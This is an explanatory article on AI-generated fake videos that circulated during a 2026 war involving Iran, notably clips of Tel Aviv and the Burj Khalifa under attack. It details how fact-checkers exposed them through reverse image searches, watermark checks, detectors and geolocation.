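# The most-viewed AI-generated fake videos of the 2026 Iran war and how they were debunked

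## The war, the videos and the ways of checking them

In March 2026, during the first weeks of the American and Israeli war against Iran, videos of events that never happened drew millions of views on X and other social media. They appeared to show missiles levelling Tel Aviv, the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai on fire, a hit on the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, downed American warplanes and weeping Israeli soldiers. The best-known clips came from video generators, programs such as Google's Veo or OpenAI's Sora that make a short film from a written description. Journalists and independent analysts showed that the clips were fake using methods such as comparing a ship's deck with press photographs and reading an invisible watermark.

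The war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel launched joint strikes on Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, the Gulf states and US forces in the region, so real explosions occurred in several of the places shown in the fakes. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records a ceasefire on 8 April and a memorandum signed on 18 June. These interrupted the fighting, but heavy strikes resumed on 8 July, and the 60 days allotted for a final agreement ran out on 17 August. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December the US military was still blockading Iranian ports, tankers were coming under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, and the two sides had no deal.

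### The fakes of June 2025

Iran and Israel had already fought for twelve days in June 2025, when ruined Israeli cities and downed jets were also favourite subjects of fakes. In *The First AI War*, Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation based in Canada, says its staff expected the usual flood of old pictures with new captions when explosions shook Tehran on 13 June. They found none, because residents were posting so much genuine footage. Some users wrongly dismissed genuine pictures as fakes, including one of a corpse in the rubble that they said was from Syria.

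The AI-generated videos appeared after Iran fired missiles back. The Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language Iranian newspaper, posted a clip on X showing a wrecked city from above, with the caption "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". The clip came from an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes scenes of imaginary destruction, and the post stayed online after Factnameh debunked it. Iranian state television widely broadcast a picture of a crashed Israeli F-35 fighter that was probably AI-generated. For weeks, officials and state media repeated the claim that Iran had shot down several of these jets, until state television withdrew it on 10 July.

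Supporters of Israel also spread fakes, such as an AI-generated video of Iranians cheering "We Love Israel!", although BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that pro-Israeli accounts mainly recirculated old clips of Iranian protests. The same investigation, *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, found that the three most viewed fake videos of that war had together passed 100 million views across several platforms. A view count is a platform's tally of how often a post was displayed or played. One person can add to it many times, and it includes people who scrolled past in disbelief as well as those who were convinced.

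### AI-generated video and other misleading footage

An AI-generated video is a clip whose images came from a generative model rather than a camera or a game engine. In March 2026, such clips circulated alongside much other misleading material. The distinction matters because a test that exposes an AI-generated video may not expose old footage presented as new.

Game footage is a recording from a military video game or simulator passed off as real combat. The news agency AFP reported on 4 March, in *'Narrative war'* (2026), that game clips presented as Iranian missile strikes, along with AI-generated pictures of sinking American warships, were drawing millions of views. A game engine calculates its pictures from three-dimensional models, so a jet in a game keeps its shape from one second to the next. The usual way to expose such a clip is to find the same aircraft, scenery or on-screen display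 in the game.

People can mislead viewers without any software by putting a new caption on old footage. In *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (2026), Loreben Tuquero of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact collected examples from the first two weeks of the war. X users had presented a 2015 chemical warehouse explosion in the Chinese city of Tianjin as an event of the Iran war, which Tuquero showed by comparing the post with a BBC video from that year. Others reused film of Iranian missile strikes on Israel in 2024 and June 2025. A clip that supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh in fact showed an earlier car accident, according to *AI on the frontlines*, a digest of checks by members of the European Broadcasting Union. A search for signs of AI would find nothing in any of these cases, because the footage is authentic and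 only the date, place or described event is wrong.

Real pictures altered with AI are harder to sort, because most of the image is genuine and can match other real photographs in most respects. Somebody used AI to turn a modest cloud of smoke in a photograph of a US base in Iraq into a huge explosion. The Tehran Times shared a supposed satellite photograph of heavy damage at the US naval base in Bahrain. It seems to have been based on a genuine satellite image from February 2025. Sometimes only the sound is artificial. The official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. Fact-checkers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE found that the picture was real and the voice was AI-generated.

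### From prompt to clip

To make an AI-generated video, a user types a written description of the scene, called a prompt. It might describe missiles falling on a coastal city at night, filmed on a shaky phone from a balcony. Many generators also accept a still image as a starting point. A few minutes later the user has a clip, often with sound.

Most current video generators are diffusion models. Their developers take a very large collection of captioned videos, add random noise to them, and train a neural network to estimate the added noise. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate which part to remove, and repeats this step, typically dozens of times, until a moving picture is left. At every step, a numerical version of the prompt steers the result towards footage like the training videos that had similar captions. The network processes many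 frames together, which keeps the movement smooth.

This procedure doesn't use a map or a ship's plans. Training produces a very good statistical model of how explosions, crowds and phone footage look, but a much weaker one of how a particular street in Tel Aviv is laid out. The program also doesn't keep a list of the objects in the scene, so a badge or a bystander can disappear from one moment to the next. Much of the checking described below relies on one of these two weaknesses.

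In *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech*, Copeland reported for BBC Verify that the generators in common use in March 2026 included Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, the Chinese app Seedance and Grok, the AI system built into X. Specialists he interviewed stressed price and ease of use more than any single technical advance. One of them, Timothy Graham of the Queensland University of Technology, said that work which once needed professional video production now took minutes.

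These programs produced short clips. Processing many frames together takes a lot of memory and computing power, and longer clips need more of both, so companies capped the length. Veo's limit was eight seconds. Tuquero therefore advised readers to be suspicious of a war video about eight seconds long, or a longer one made up entirely of shots of eight seconds or less, since a maker can join several generated clips together. Length was only a hint, because news editors also cut real footage into short shots, and many people film an explosion for only a few seconds before they run.

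The hint was also becoming less useful as fact-checkers gave it. On 12 March, the day Tuquero's advice appeared, OpenAI added longer clips and a way to extend existing ones to Sora's API, which lets other companies' software use the model, TechInformed reported. By November 2026 the usual clip length had reached 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026).

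OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and set 24 September as the last day of the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The closure did not affect clips that people had already exported. Veo is still available, and Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* page presents that version as the company's leading video model. In August, *Sora 2* (2026), a guide by invideo, which sells video software, still listed Seedance 2.0 among the current alternatives.

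### How investigators check a clip

Most checks begin with watching the clip for artefacts, which are visible or audible errors typical of generated video. Checkers play the clip slowly, frame by frame if necessary, and follow one object at a time. A person may pass behind a car and never come out on the other side, or shadows may fall in directions that don't match the light. Tal Hagin, an Israeli analyst who works from publicly available material, told Tuquero to look for inconsistent lighting, distorted text and unnatural textures. Sound can also reveal a fake, as when a street under bombardment is oddly quiet or the voices form no words.

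The fakes of June 2025 contained many such errors, which later generators make less often. In a TikTok video of supposed strike damage in Iran, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found a distorted teddy bear, far too clean for its surroundings, and firefighters who stood motionless and then vanished, according to the EBU's *Old and AI-generated content circulates amid Middle East conflict*. Factnameh found driverless trucks in a video of missiles that Pakistan had supposedly sent to Iran, and signs in meaningless near-Hebrew at an Israeli peace protest that never took place.

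Comparing a clip with real photographs or maps takes more work. The investigator has to pick something in the clip that exists in the real world and has a fixed form, such as a building, a coastline or the markings on a deck, then collect dated photographs or satellite images of it and check the features that could not have changed in the meantime. For a street scene, the names on shops and road signs can identify a place to look up on Google Maps. The satellite picture of the base in Bahrain was suspicious because it matched the image from February 2025 too closely. Three vehicles stood in exactly the same spots in both, though the two were supposedly taken about a year apart.

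The same technique can confirm real footage. After an attack on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed at least 168 people, members of the EBU network located the site on satellite images by two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, which they recognised from signs in Farsi. They then used eyewitness videos to further confirm the area.

A reverse image search uses a picture instead of words as its query. The investigator saves one or more frames of the video and uploads them to a service such as Google or TinEye, which returns pages with the same or similar pictures. Sorting these by date helps find the earliest known posting of the clip. If that posting is older than the event, the caption is false, whether or not the clip is real. In June 2025, users shared an AI-generated picture of a bomb crater as proof of an Iranian strike on Israel, but it came from an art account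 that had published it before the war.

The first upload can also identify the maker. People who copy a video rarely copy its description, so an "AI" label or a creator's statement that the video is AI-generated may survive only on the original post. This is how AFP (2025) traced a set of widely shared clips from the June war to a TikTok account that produces AI-generated content. The useful evidence in a Google image search is the list of matching pages and their dates. Google may also show an AI-written summary above the matches, but the monitoring company NewsGuard found inaccurate summaries of fakes from the 2026 war.

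Some AI generators watermark their output. Google's tools add SynthID, a pattern too faint to see but regular enough for Google's software to recognise. Anyone can upload a doubtful image to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and ask whether it contains SynthID. RTVE's fact-checkers used the detector on a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag published by the Iranian embassy in Austria, and it confirmed that the picture came from Google's AI. The detector also showed that a Google tool had generated or edited the Bahrain satellite picture, though the watermark alone cannot show which. A negative result is weak evidence that a clip is real, since one made with Seedance or Sora would not carry SynthID.

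Looking for visible logos is a cruder check that needs no software. X users shared several images of American soldiers in Iranian captivity that still had the Gemini logo in the bottom right corner.

A detector is a program, such as Hive Moderation, that scores how likely a clip is to be AI-generated. Its developers train it on large sets of real and generated material until it can separate the two by statistical traces that people do not notice. The investigator uploads the file and receives a score, usually a percentage. In 2025, Factnameh got 98% for the picture of the crashed F-35, but it also relied on visible errors in the picture. The Star of David on the jet was in the wrong place, and the grass around the wreck was untouched. A general chatbot is not a detector, though many people used one that way. It may answer the question "is this real?" fluently without analysing the picture.

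The last method is to look beyond the clip for other evidence of the event. An attack on a large city or a warship causes damage and has many witnesses, most of them with phones. Investigators therefore search for videos from other angles, reports by news organisations with people on the spot, official statements and later satellite images. Iran's real strikes on the US Fifth Fleet headquarters in Bahrain left this kind of evidence, including several separate videos that BBC Verify authenticated. A video of a spectacular event is suspect if no other camera recorded it, but how suspect depends on the place. The United Arab Emirates has strict rules on what people may post, so a shortage of second videos from Dubai means less than it would from Tel Aviv.

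### The choice of cases

No complete ranking of the fake videos of 2026 exists. Copies of one clip can be spread across many accounts and platforms, and fact-checkers count only the ones they find. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reported that the British charity Full Fact identified at least 20 widely shared examples of misleading images and videos early in the war and warned that these were only a fraction of the total. BBC Verify put the combined views of the AI-generated material it had found in the hundreds of millions, but did not rank the material by views. Part of the incentive to post it was X's revenue-sharing scheme, which pays eligible subscribers according to the engagement their posts attract.

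The five cases below were chosen for their reported view counts and press attention. This favours X, where view counts are public and many fact-checkers work. A clip that spread mainly through private messages could have reached more people than any of the five without being counted.

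## Missiles falling on Tel Aviv and Israeli cities in ruins

At least seven fact-checking teams examined a ten-second clip of missiles landing on Tel Aviv. It shows several white smoke trails crossing a clear blue sky, followed by explosions in a densely built residential area, with high-rise buildings in the background. By 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the war, X users were posting it as footage of a real attack. Iranian missiles were hitting the city at the time, so a real attack was plausible.

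### The first upload of the skyline clip

In *Video Does NOT Show Real Bombing Of Tel Aviv In March 2026*, published by the American fact-checking site Lead Stories, Malashenko (2026) traced the clip to linked Facebook and Instagram accounts that had posted it on 2 March. Šehović (2026), in *AI Videos and Images Do Not Show Real Scenes From the War*, identified the Facebook page as "Vids Booster". Alt News' *Documenting the war or fabricating it?* (2026) traced the clip on Instagram to a post dated 3 March by an account called ParallelVerse. The one-day difference may come from time zones, since Alt News is in India and Malashenko works in New York.

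The Facebook and Instagram posts that Malashenko found had the same long caption, which describes a scene in the present tense and reads like a prompt for a video generator. In the caption, the camera is at "a distant vantage point overlooking Tel Aviv", already zoomed in on the skyline. It describes high-rise buildings against the sky, faint sirens and a bright streak coming down towards the city, and says the picture shakes a little as the person filming adjusts the zoom. Witnesses don't usually describe their own footage this way, and the shaking written into this scene would be accidental in a real phone video.

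The caption ended with a notice: "This video is created with AI and is intended for entertainment purposes only." Alt News found the same notice under the ParallelVerse post. Atkinson (2026) also found it after a reverse image search led to Instagram, and reported it in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP.

This notice is the best evidence that the clip is AI-made. Someone who had filmed a real missile strike would have had little reason to label the footage as AI-made. An account could have stolen a real video and labeled it that way, but the prompt-like caption and visual errors make that very unlikely. The upload date is much weaker evidence, because Iran had been attacking Israel since 28 February and a genuine video from 2 March could have reached X a day late.

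The people who copied the clip to X replaced its caption with their own. The post that Malashenko examined had an Arabic caption that translates as "Israel is burning now", followed by a joke about a lost afternoon nap.

### Errors in the skyline clip

Malashenko also examined the clip's visuals. Smoke from a burning building normally keeps rising from the same place and drifts downwind in a fairly steady stream. In the clip, it left the supposed impact site within seconds in separate, strangely shaped batches. Some cars parked in the street were already deformed, although nothing seemed to have hit them.

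Four detectors then analysed the clip. Hive Moderation put the probability of AI generation at 98.3%, Sightengine at 98%, Illuminarty at more than 90% based on a single frame, and AI or Not at 79%. Hive and Sightengine also estimate which program made a clip, and both suggested OpenAI's Sora. That attribution is a statistical guess, but the clip's ten-second length is compatible with Sora and too long for a single eight-second output from Google's Veo.

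Other fact-checkers noticed different errors. Atkinson pointed to a misshapen Israeli flag seven seconds into the video and to warped rooftop structures that seemed to be solar panels. Alt News said the missiles appeared to explode before hitting anything and the explosions threw out no debris. In the Euronews fact-check *Did you spot these fake videos about the Iran war?*, Paternoster and Schumann (2026) found duplicated rooftops and unnaturally orange smoke.

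They also heard no sirens, although the original caption mentioned them. Either the generator failed to produce them or somebody changed the sound in a later copy. The missing sirens are weak evidence, because a real recording could begin after the alarm had stopped. The errors in the solar panels and cars are better evidence. These are rigid objects with familiar shapes, several teams independently found the errors, and anyone with the clip can check them.

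### One clip under several captions

The clip circulated under so many captions that it could easily be mistaken for several different videos. HonestReporting (2026), a pro-Israel media monitoring group, reproduced the best-known caption, "Tel Aviv, stripped of illusion, as you have never witnessed it", from a post by X user Abdulruhman Ismail. Alt News began its check with a post Ismail made the same day, 3 March, and found the AI notice on Instagram. Paternoster and Schumann also took their still from Ismail's account. This connects the "stripped of illusion" post to the upload that Malashenko found.

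Two more Indian fact-checks examined a post by an X account called Iran's Today. Alphonso (2026), in *Video Of Iranian Missiles Bombarding Tel Aviv Is AI-Generated*, written for the fact-checking site BOOM, described the same distorted cars and solar panels and named the same Times of India video report that Alt News had named. The Quint's *AI Clip Passed off as Real Visuals of Iran’s Missile Attack* also noted bent panels and damaged cars that nothing had struck. Šehović, writing for the Bosnian site Raskrinkavanje, cited the Lead Stories analysis for the video's origin. No team published a frame-by-frame comparison of all these copies, but the shared notice, post and errors leave little doubt that they are the same clip.

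| Copy of the skyline clip | Reported views | Examined by |
|---|---|---|
| X, "Israel is burning now" | not reported | Malashenko |
| X, "Tel Aviv, stripped of illusion" | about 3.8 million | Alt News |
| X, "Iran's massive missile attack on Tel Aviv, Israel" | about 61,000 | The Quint; Alphonso |
| Facebook page of Tutinske novine, a news portal | 38,000 | Šehović |
| Facebook, "The footage has been verified as genuine" | not reported | Atkinson |

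The three posts with known view counts together drew about 3.9 million views, nearly all of them on Ismail's post. The true total must be higher, because Paternoster and Schumann also found the clip on TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but gave no separate counts for those platforms.

BBC Verify found an AI-generated video of missiles striking Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts, which users shared tens of thousands of times. This was probably the skyline clip too, because the subject and the week match, and in both cases X users asked the chatbot Grok about the video and it often replied, wrongly, that the video was real. But the BBC's description mentions only missiles and the sound of explosions, without a caption, an account or a particular error, so it would also fit several of the clips described below.

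### People and newsrooms that shared it as real

A former French ambassador to Israel, whom HonestReporting did not name, took the clip for real footage. It shows apartment blocks from a distance, so even a viewer who knows Tel Aviv would have few landmarks to check. Bushra Shaikh, a British commentator, also posted the clip and later took it down.

Several Indian news organisations used the clip. The Times of India put it in a video report with a headline about Iranian missiles bypassing Israel's defences. Alphonso said the newspaper had misreported the clip as a real incident. Alt News added that the newspaper had credited the footage to Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, and had noted that it was unverified. The headline did not include this caveat. Live Hindustan presented the clip as true without giving a source, and TV9 Bharatvarsh used it in a report but later deleted its post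 on X.

In the Balkans, Tutinske novine published the clip on Facebook on 3 March, and other pages there got tens of thousands of views with it. On 6 March, four days after the original went online, the page of an association of Turks in Serbia posted stills from the clip and said the attack was "currently underway".

Šehović found another fake, a collage of supposed pictures of the attack with the CNN logo and a headline saying that Iran had shattered the Iron Dome, Israel's best-known air defence system. A Google search found no such CNN article. The pictures looked more like illustrations than photographs, and Hive gave a 99% probability that they were AI-generated.

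### The marina that is not in Tel Aviv

Another ten-second clip appears to show a night attack on the Tel Aviv waterfront, filmed from a balcony with an Israeli flag. A glowing projectile falls, and a huge explosion lights up the harbour. Ahmed Wael Hamdan, an X user who describes himself as a journalist from Gaza, posted it on 3 March. Alt News recorded 1.4 million views for his post and about 50,000 for another by a Pakistani journalist, who captioned it "Tel Aviv right now".

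No fact-checker reported finding an original upload of this clip with an AI label, so the evidence that it is fake comes from the footage itself. Thompson (2026), in *Fake Video Does NOT Show Supersonic Iranian Rockets Really Striking*, another Lead Stories check, noted that the flag flaps in a light breeze while its pole vibrates as if in a gale. The water reflects the explosion but not the bright incoming rocket. A camera should have recorded both reflections, although the angle could in principle have hidden one.

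The geography is stronger evidence against the clip. A breakwater surrounds Tel Aviv's only marina, except for a small opening for boats. Beyond it is the open Mediterranean, and the nearest land in that direction is Cyprus, at least 150 miles (240 km) away. The marina in the clip has no breakwater. Behind the boats is a strip of land with city lights, and behind that is a second lit coastline.

A tall, brightly lit building shaped like a leaf also appears on the right of the picture. Thompson found nothing like it in a 2021 drone video of the real marina. Since it could have been built after 2021, Thompson also checked Instant Street View and Google Earth Pro, and neither showed it. A Google Lens search suggested the Burj Al Arab, a sail-shaped hotel in Dubai.

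That result raised the possibility that the clip was real footage from Dubai, where debris from an Iranian drone had damaged the hotel on 28 February, but the surroundings rule this out. Unlike the building in the clip, the Burj Al Arab stands on its own artificial island with a bridge to the shore. The generator was probably trained on many pictures of luxury waterfronts with this hotel, and probably produced something similar because the prompt described a marina. Thompson suspected that the flag appeared because the prompt had specified Israel.

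Alt News focused on the video's sound and how the people in it behave. The bang comes at the same instant as the flash, though the explosion is far from the balcony. Sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre, so a real recording would have a clear delay. The voices sound flat and take turns, like actors reading lines. The camera moves only slightly at the explosion and steadies at once, and the person holding it stays put. The steady camera and the person's lack of reaction are weaker evidence than the missing delay, because phones can stabilise video and frightened people react in different ways.

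*X cracks down on AI-generated war footage*, Tress's report for The Times of Israel, says X's head of product singled out an AI-generated video of an airstrike on Tel Aviv, posted by a self-described "journalist from northern Gaza". The account may be Hamdan's, but the report does not name it.

### Falling buildings

Many of the other fakes show a single building collapsing at close range. These videos give fact-checkers more evidence than shots of a distant skyline, because they can easily see the order of events and how the debris behaves.

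A clip with more than a million views on X appears to show a missile hitting a building in Tel Aviv. *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, notes that the antennas on the roof collapse before the missile arrives. The building on the left then topples onto another one, which remains intact. AI video generators do not calculate physical forces, so they can show damage before the impact that causes it.

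Instagram users linked one clip to a hypersonic missile strike on 12 March. Sharon (2026), in *Iranian hypersonic missile destroys Tel Aviv building?*, examined it for the Indian site NewsMeter. After the explosion in the clip, part of a building is rubble and the surviving part has an entirely new side. Debris falls onto the road and disappears a few seconds later. Two detection tools, Sightengine and Hive, put the probability of AI generation at 89% and 99.9%. Iran did attack Israel that day, but a reverse image search found no news organisation using the footage.

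Detectors gave a less decisive result for a video of a night scene in an unnamed Israeli city. An Instagram account posted it on 12 March with an Arabic caption about missiles raining down on central Israel. Stew Peters, a far-right American broadcaster, posted it on X on 18 March and wrote that life can sometimes be "so unbelievably beautiful". In an update to *Video Purportedly Showing Iranian Missiles Striking Israel At Night Is AI Generated*, Thompson (2026) reported a Hive score of only 67.7%.

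The visible errors were clearer evidence than the score. A small lit structure in the lower right corner seems to crumble as the video opens, then is intact a moment later. The tall buildings on either side of the explosions move up and down relative to one another, which Thompson compared to pieces floating on waves. A shaking camera would move the whole skyline together. The copy on X still had the Instagram account's watermark, which led to the original. The original had no AI label, but its much higher resolution made the errors easier to see.

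Some widely viewed clips are hard to match with any of these. *Iran War and AI Fuel Fake Images* (Benson and Novoselsky, 2026), written for the Israeli news agency TPS-IL, describes a video of Tel Aviv apartment blocks collapsing under missile fire, with millions of views on X and TikTok. It could be the clip with the falling antennas, another copy of the skyline clip or a different video, so adding its views to theirs could count the same posts twice. The same problem applies to a video of an "Israeli city in ruins". The news report *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* listed it among the videos still on X a week after the company announced penalties for unlabelled AI war footage.

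In *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, Factnameh described a video of many missiles falling on Israeli cities. It cited two signs that the video was AI-generated, which were that the missiles fall like rain and that they make no sound on impact. Missing sound is suspicious at close range, but an uploader can also remove the sound from a genuine video.

### Famous targets

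Other makers or sharers claimed their clips showed a particular place, usually one with military or political importance. On 1 March, a Facebook user posted a video of missiles supposedly striking Netanyahu's headquarters and residence, and called it good news before iftar, the evening meal that ends the daily Ramadan fast. Tabassum (2026) debunked the video for the Bangladeshi group Dismislab in *Video of missiles striking Netanyahu’s headquarters and residence is AI-generated*.

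Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, was another frequent subject. On 17 March, *AI, Old Videos Falsely Linked to Iranian Strikes On Tel Aviv* (Alphonso, 2026) examined three videos of supposed strikes on the city, including one on a Mossad research complex. Two were probably AI-generated, and the third was an older video from Hong Kong. In early April, mostly pro-Iranian accounts shared a clip of a supposed explosion at Mossad's headquarters. The Express Tribune's *Viral video claiming to show Iranian strike on Mossad HQ* (2026) identified it as AI-generated because of its visual inconsistencies.

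A clip that names its target should be easier to check, unless the site is secret or closed and few people have seen it. One video shows a man filming massive explosions by the sea, and the people who shared it said that Iran had hit an Israeli nuclear site. Israel's best-known nuclear complex, near Dimona, is in the desert, but it also has a nuclear research centre at Soreq, close to the Mediterranean coast, so the seaside setting does not disprove the claim.

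The Quint's *AI-Generated Video Falsely Shared With Claims of an Iranian Attack on Israel* reports that searches using several frames from the clip found no credible report of such an attack. The fact-checkers also found no SynthID watermark, but its absence rules out very little. The water and sky change texture in a way that real ones do not, and the falling debris and the wave around the buildings move unnaturally. DeepFake-O-Meter, a detection tool from the University at Buffalo, classified the clip as AI-generated.

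In August 2026, long after the first weeks of the war, an X account that presents itself as a source of real-time military news posted a video of a supposed recent Iranian strike on Ben Gurion Airport, outside Tel Aviv. The post got more than 2,200 likes. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, found the same video in a Facebook post dated 8 March, so it could not show a recent strike. Inconsistencies in the airport's infrastructure and the workers' clothes also suggest that the video was AI-generated.

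Another fake video of the airport appeared on 24 September. It shows people screaming and running as a roof collapses after an explosion, and the X user who posted it said that a hypersonic missile had just struck the airport. According to the Italian fact-check *Questo video di un attacco iraniano all’aeroporto di Tel Aviv è falso* (Facta, 2026), the building looks more like a shopping centre. The scene contains typical AI errors, and there was no verified report of an Iranian attack on the airport at the end of September.

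### Old clips presented as new attacks

Some of the AI-generated videos of ruins predated the war. HonestReporting reported that on 1 March, Israeli analyst Tal Hagin identified a video then circulating as an AI-generated clip from June 2025.

Some of the fakes shared during the twelve-day war of 2025 predated it. Full Fact found that accounts with the same branding on Instagram and TikTok had first posted an AI-generated video of Tel Aviv in ruins on 28 May, about two weeks before the fighting began. People later used the clip as evidence of war damage. It had more than 39,000 shares on TikTok. In the first shot, two cars approach each other at a junction and merge into one.

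Paternoster and Schumann found a real video, falsely captioned as showing missile strikes in the centre of Tel Aviv, with more than 4 million views on X, slightly more than Ismail's post of the skyline clip. It shows supporters of the Algerian football club CR Belouizdad celebrating with fireworks. The Euronews team matched the scene to Al Mokrani Square in Algiers. The team had already debunked the same video in 2023, when users presented it as an Israeli attack on Gaza.

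Real footage of earlier Iranian attacks was harder to recognise as misleading because it showed the right country and the right attacker. PolitiFact (2026) examined a 1 March post in which a man supposedly shouts that a military airport is gone. A military correspondent for Israeli public television had posted the footage in October 2024, when Iran fired about 180 missiles at Israel. AFP also found pro-Iranian accounts using old videos to exaggerate the damage from the new strikes.

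### What Iranian missiles hit in Israel

Iranian missiles killed and injured people in Israel from the first days of the war. On 1 March, one struck a residential block in Tel Aviv, killing a woman and injuring dozens, according to a Times of Israel report that Alphonso cited when fact-checking the skyline clip. *'Tel Aviv Destroyed'* (Lax, 2026) includes a Reuters photograph, taken the same day, of emergency workers at the site of another Iranian strike, in Beit Shemesh, a city between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem.

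On 3 March, the day the skyline clip spread on X, Israel's military reported that Iranian strikes had hit central parts of the country, including Tel Aviv. Šehović pointed readers to authentic photographs and videos of that day's attacks. A person who saw the fake and searched for news of an attack on Tel Aviv would have found real reports with the right date and place, which could confirm the caption but not the video.

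This limits what a checker can conclude from news coverage. For the skyline clip, it was more useful to look for independent pictures of the same buildings, smoke trails and explosions than to confirm that Iran had attacked Tel Aviv. Scale is also a clue, because the reports describe strikes on particular places, such as the residential block, while the fakes tend to show whole districts under bombardment or a city in ruins. Destruction on that scale would have remained visible for months from the street and from satellites.

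On 18 March, debris from Iranian missiles intercepted by Israel's air defences severely damaged three private jets at Ben Gurion Airport, according to a Reuters report cited by Annie Lab. The AI-generated video of a strike on the airport had already been on Facebook for ten days.

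## The Burj Khalifa on fire

In the first days of March 2026, fact-checkers described at least four AI-generated videos of an attack on or near the Burj Khalifa. The most viewed shows the tower in flames while a crowd runs towards it. In the others, a missile hits the tower, two jets fly past it before explosions in the distance, or the building topples. All had much the same caption, that Iran had struck Dubai, so it is easy to mistake a fact-check of one video for a fact-check of another.

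### The joke about 1,800 missiles

The X account @MojtabaSpoof published the earliest known post of the flames clip on 2 March. In a caption that began "We fired 1,800 missiles at the Burj Khalifa", the account boasted that none had missed. Tereszcuk (2026) examined the post for Lead Stories in *FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran*.

The account parodies Mojtaba Khamenei, whose father, the supreme leader, was killed on 28 February. The number of missiles in the caption is absurdly high and seems meant to mock the boasts of Iranian officials. The Emirati authorities counted 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and 541 drones in 24 hours of attacks on the whole country, according to DW's *Iran strikes highlight Dubai influencers' free speech limits* (2026). The caption claims Iran fired more than ten times as many missiles at the Burj Khalifa alone, and the video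 shows the building still standing.

Readers had to notice the handle to get the joke. X shows the handle beside a display name that users can choose freely, and this account's display name was "Mojtaba Khamenei". Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic of AI-Generated War* describes a similar problem with accounts whose names are so long that the word "parody" appears only on the profile page. The Khamenei parody account also had a blue tick, which X sells to subscribers. Khamenei's official account, @Rahbarenghelab_, had one too on 12 March, according to Asia Business Daily's *Khamenei's Blue Badge?"... U.S. Civil Group Protests 'X Premium Account'*. NDTV's *Mojataba Khamenei's Cardboard Cutout Video Viral Amid His Public Absence* dates his appointment as his father's successor to early March. Anyone who saw the post after that could have mistaken it for a statement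 by Iran's new leader.

The joke became harder to recognise when people copied the clip. *Video claiming Iranian 1,800-rocket attack on Dubai’s Burj Khalifa is AI‑generated* (2026), by the Thai public broadcaster Thai PBS, examines one copy that had 50,000 views. The user who posted it had changed "We fired" to "Iran fired" and added hashtags for the US Air Force, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Netanyahu. The changed word made a fictional boast look like a news report. A line under the video still credited "Mojtaba Khamenei", which readers could mistake for confirmation from Tehran.

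Thai PBS followed the credit to the parody account's post, where other X users had added a correction, called a Community Note, saying that the video was AI-generated and had "nothing to do with reality".

Several fact-checkers also missed or omitted the joke. The Quint's *This Video of Fire Engulfing the Burj Khalifa in United Arab Emirates Is AI* (Anand) named the account only as "Mojtaba Khamenei". BOOM (2026) attributed the post to "a verified X user", and Tereszcuk printed the full handle without comment. All were right about the video, but their readers would not have learned that the claim began as satire.

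### The search for an earlier upload

None of these teams reported a copy from before 2 March. The parodist may have made the video or taken it from somewhere else. An AI notice and a caption that read like a prompt settled the origin of the Tel Aviv skyline clip, but nobody has reported finding either for the flames clip.

Full Fact examined a still image of the burning tower that is older than the flames clip. A Facebook user shared it on 28 February, the first day of the war. It shows burning debris falling from the tower, with emergency vehicles and people leaving the area in the foreground. It contained a SynthID watermark, so somebody had created or altered it with Google's AI. Someone could have given this image, or one like it, to a video generator to make the flames clip, but no fact-checker has published a comparison, and the crowds in the two move in opposite directions.

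It is also unclear which program made the clip. BOOM reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, had found Sora metadata (information stored in a file that can name the program that made it) in several recent fake war videos. As BOOM reported it, Bier's statement was general and did not identify the program that made this clip.

### Errors in the flames clip

Anand found several places where people in the crowd merge with one another, and BOOM described the same error on 5 March. This is good evidence of AI generation, because heavy compression can blur small figures in a much-copied video but doesn't usually merge them. Anand also thought the picture looked too smooth, which is weaker evidence because phone cameras and compression can smooth real footage too.

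Thai PBS focused on the fire. The smoke repeats the same movements and drifts too stiffly for the strong wind at that height. The flames cast no natural reflections on the tower or nearby glass, and the source of the fire seems to float away from the building. A fire that large should also have broken windows and damaged the exterior much more than the video shows.

Thai PBS added that the Burj Khalifa has advanced fire-suppression systems, but this argument is less persuasive because such systems can fail and a missile could destroy them. Tall buildings in the Emirates have burned before. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that one of the old videos recirculated during the war showed a 2015 fire at a residential building in Sharjah, next to Dubai.

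The comparison with Google Maps is more useful. Thai PBS put a frame from the clip beside a picture of the real tower and found clear differences in the lower part, but did not list them. The real tower is easy to recognise from a distance, but its three wings step back at different heights as it rises, and a generator could easily get these details wrong.

Hive Moderation gave the clip a 99.9% probability of being AI-generated in the checks by Tereszcuk and Thai PBS, and more than 99% in Anand's. These results are not fully independent, because they come from the same detector and the same clip. Anand also used DeepFake-O-Meter, which runs several detectors on one file. Three of those detectors classified the clip as AI-generated, but Anand did not report results from any others.

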